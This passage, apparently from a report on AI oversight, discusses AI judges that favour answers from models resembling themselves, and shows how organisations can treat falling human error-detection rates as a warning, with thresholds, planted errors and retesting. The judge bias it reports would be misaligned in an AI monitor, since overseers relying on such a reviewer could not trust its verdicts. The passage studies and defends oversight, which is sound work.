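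AI judges also favoured models that resembled them. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues found this bias in all nine judges they tested, even after adjusting for accuracy.

The models in that study are also obsolete, and multiple-choice questions leave few ways to be wrong. Newer models' errors might differ more in long pieces of work. Until someone tests this, an organisation shouldn't assume that two AI reviewers from different companies are independent.

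### Using the trend as a warning

A falling detection rate is a good reason to act before oversight fails. An organisation can choose the lowest rate it would accept for a particular kind of error and set a warning threshold above it. Suppose the minimum is 50%, detection has been falling by about 10 points per model generation, and better tools or training would take one generation to arrive. The organisation should then act when the true rate reaches 60%. A test with 100 flawed items has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the warning threshold should be a measured rate of about 70%. With 400 items, the threshold could be 65%.

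The threshold works only if the false alarm rate stays about the same and the flawed items resemble the ones reviewers will meet at work. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that experts have already verified, and testing people again after they have used an automated checker for some time.

An organisation can also use a trend to decide when to retest. Obvious occasions include a new model generation and a change in the model's training, its default style or the tools reviewers use. A result that departs sharply from the trend is worth testing again before anyone relies on it, because a different prompt or group of reviewers could be the cause. Anchors kept from earlier rounds would help to check this.

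We can't predict from the present data when people will become unable to oversee AI. The data come mostly from tests of whether people can recognise AI output, and the pace of progress has already surprised most forecasters. Recognising AI text is a different task from finding errors in it, so chance-level performance at recognition doesn't justify removing human reviewers from work where they can still find errors.

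A steady detection rate does not show that a system is safe to use, since reviewers who do well in a test may have no time to check output at work. Deciding whether to give an AI system more authority requires evidence from the actual task.
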